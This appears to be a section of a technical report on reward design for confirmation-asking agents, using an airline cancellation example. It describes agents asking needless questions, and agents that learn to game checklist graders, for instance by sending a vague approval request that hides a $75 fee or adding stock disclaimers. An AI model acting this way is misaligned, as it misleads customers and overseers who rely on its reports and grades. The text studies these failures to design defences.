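Reflection trained Beam on customer-service and assistant tasks, some of which required follow-up questions. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection added two graders to the reward for those conversations. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding an answer, for instance by asking for clarification instead. Reflection weighted each penalty based on how often human labels agreed with the grader's flags. The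 unnecessary questions became less common.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalized bad questions in the reward from the start. Their coding and research agents could ask a simulated user for help. An agent earned a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer, and lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that required extra work from the user. On vague coding requests, the share of runs with at least one question rose from 50% to 100%, while it stayed low on precise requests. When the researchers removed this part of the reward, the agent asked more and more of the questions it had penalized.

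They then had 33 people with programming experience work with the trained agent and two others on 100 coding tasks. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and participants rated the number of questions as about right in 79%. Some still complained that there were too many questions or that the questions were generic.

These were requests for missing information, but the same penalties could also discourage an agent from asking for a required confirmation. A customer who has never heard of the $75 fee has to think about it, so a simulated user might put the question in the category with the largest penalty. In the airline example, asking would then earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while skipping the question would earn 0.83. Questions that the policy requires should be exempt from the penalty.

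Training can also lead a model to ask too few questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies a dialogue task where the model asks questions to work out what the user is referring to. In one GRPO training run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 episodes. By the end of the run, it answered after one question in 84% of the episodes that needed more, and it still earned an average reward of 0.881. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training helped models recover details missing from a user's request, but when the models could choose when to stop asking, they stopped before recovering all the details they could have. Neither study used agents with tools.

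Anthropic advises developers to test both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it shouldn't, because "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". The company learned this while building tests for web search in Claude. Some queries required a search, such as one about the weather, and others didn't, such as who founded Apple. Finding the balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests. A balanced set for the airline might include:

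| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The customer asks to cancel a ticket with a $75 fee | State the fee and ask |
| The customer asks to cancel a ticket with no fee | Ask, without a fee warning |
| The customer opens with "I know about the $75 fee, go ahead and cancel" | Cancel without asking again |
| The customer approves two cancellations in one reply | Cancel both without a second question |
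| The customer asks when a flight leaves | Answer |

The size of the deduction for a needless question also affects what the agent learns. Suppose half the tasks require a confirmation, and an agent loses 0.17 for either a needless question or a skipped confirmation. Always asking and never asking then both average 0.92, while asking only when required averages 1. If the deduction for a needless question is just 0.02, always asking averages 0.99, so the agent has little incentive to learn which tasks require a confirmation.

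*LHAW* (2026) defines redundant and unnecessary questions, and a grader could use these definitions for the deduction. A question is redundant if the agent has already asked it or the user has already given the answer, and unnecessary if the task clearly states the information. Read literally, the definition of "unnecessary" covers some required confirmations, such as confirming a cancellation when the customer has already said which booking to cancel. The grader should therefore check the list of obligations first and apply these definitions only to the remaining questions.

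None of these experiments counted needless confirmations before payments, deletions or cancellations, so a developer who rewards confirmations has to measure them. The simplest way is to run the agent on tasks that need no confirmation, before and after training, and compare the share in which it asks for one.

### Confirmations that hide the fee

An agent can also learn to ask for approval without giving the customer useful information. Suppose the checklist includes "the agent mentioned charges before cancelling" and "the agent asked for approval". The message "Our usual charges may apply, shall I go ahead?" satisfies both without revealing the $75 charge.

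Training could favour this message over an honest one. Suppose the expected end state is always a cancelled booking, but 10% of simulated customers change their minds when they hear the fee. An agent that states the fee loses the end-state half of the reward in those runs and averages 0.95, while an agent that sends the vague message averages 1. The designer can remove this incentive by making the expected end state depend on what the customer decides after hearing the fee.

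The clearest evidence that models exploit loose items comes from chat answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, with a checklist for each question. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the items that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

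In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the item required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 18%, the judge inferred a statement that the answer didn't make. An item such as "the agent stated the fee and asked for approval" is prone to both errors.

A stronger judge doesn't fix badly written checklist items. After medical training with the stronger judge, judges that used the checklists preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges without the checklists preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the checklist weight was on items that reward an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy safety items of this kind by adding a standard disclaimer.

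*Content conditions* make it harder for the agent to satisfy the airline items in form only. The message that asks for approval must identify the booking and state the exact fee and refund. Code can compare the two amounts with the database, and a model judge can check that the message presents the fee as a charge the customer will pay. The agent might still put "$75" in a long paragraph of terms where the customer could overlook it, and that message would pass the code check and perhaps the judge.

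*Held-out items* can reveal that. The grader scores runs on them but leaves those scores out of the reward, so training can't optimise for them directly. One such item could test what the customer understood. Just before the cancellation, the grader gives a separate model the conversation so far and asks it what the cancellation will cost. If the share of runs that pass the trained fee item rises to 95% while only 40% pass this one, the agent has learned to satisfy the trained item's wording without serving its purpose.

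*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check for the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers on unfamiliar tasks, and the researchers track the share of items that the training judge passed but the stronger judge rejects. *RubricArmor* (2026) explains that the method also drops a random part of the checklist at each training step, so the model never trains on quite the same list twice. Dropping items at random would be risky for the warning and the yes, because the faulty run would earn full marks on any step that dropped both. It is safer to keep both items in every list and vary their wording.

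When a held-out item exposes a trick, the designer should tighten the trained item and regrade the saved runs. The designer may also want to add the held-out item to the reward, but that item then stops being an independent test and needs a replacement.
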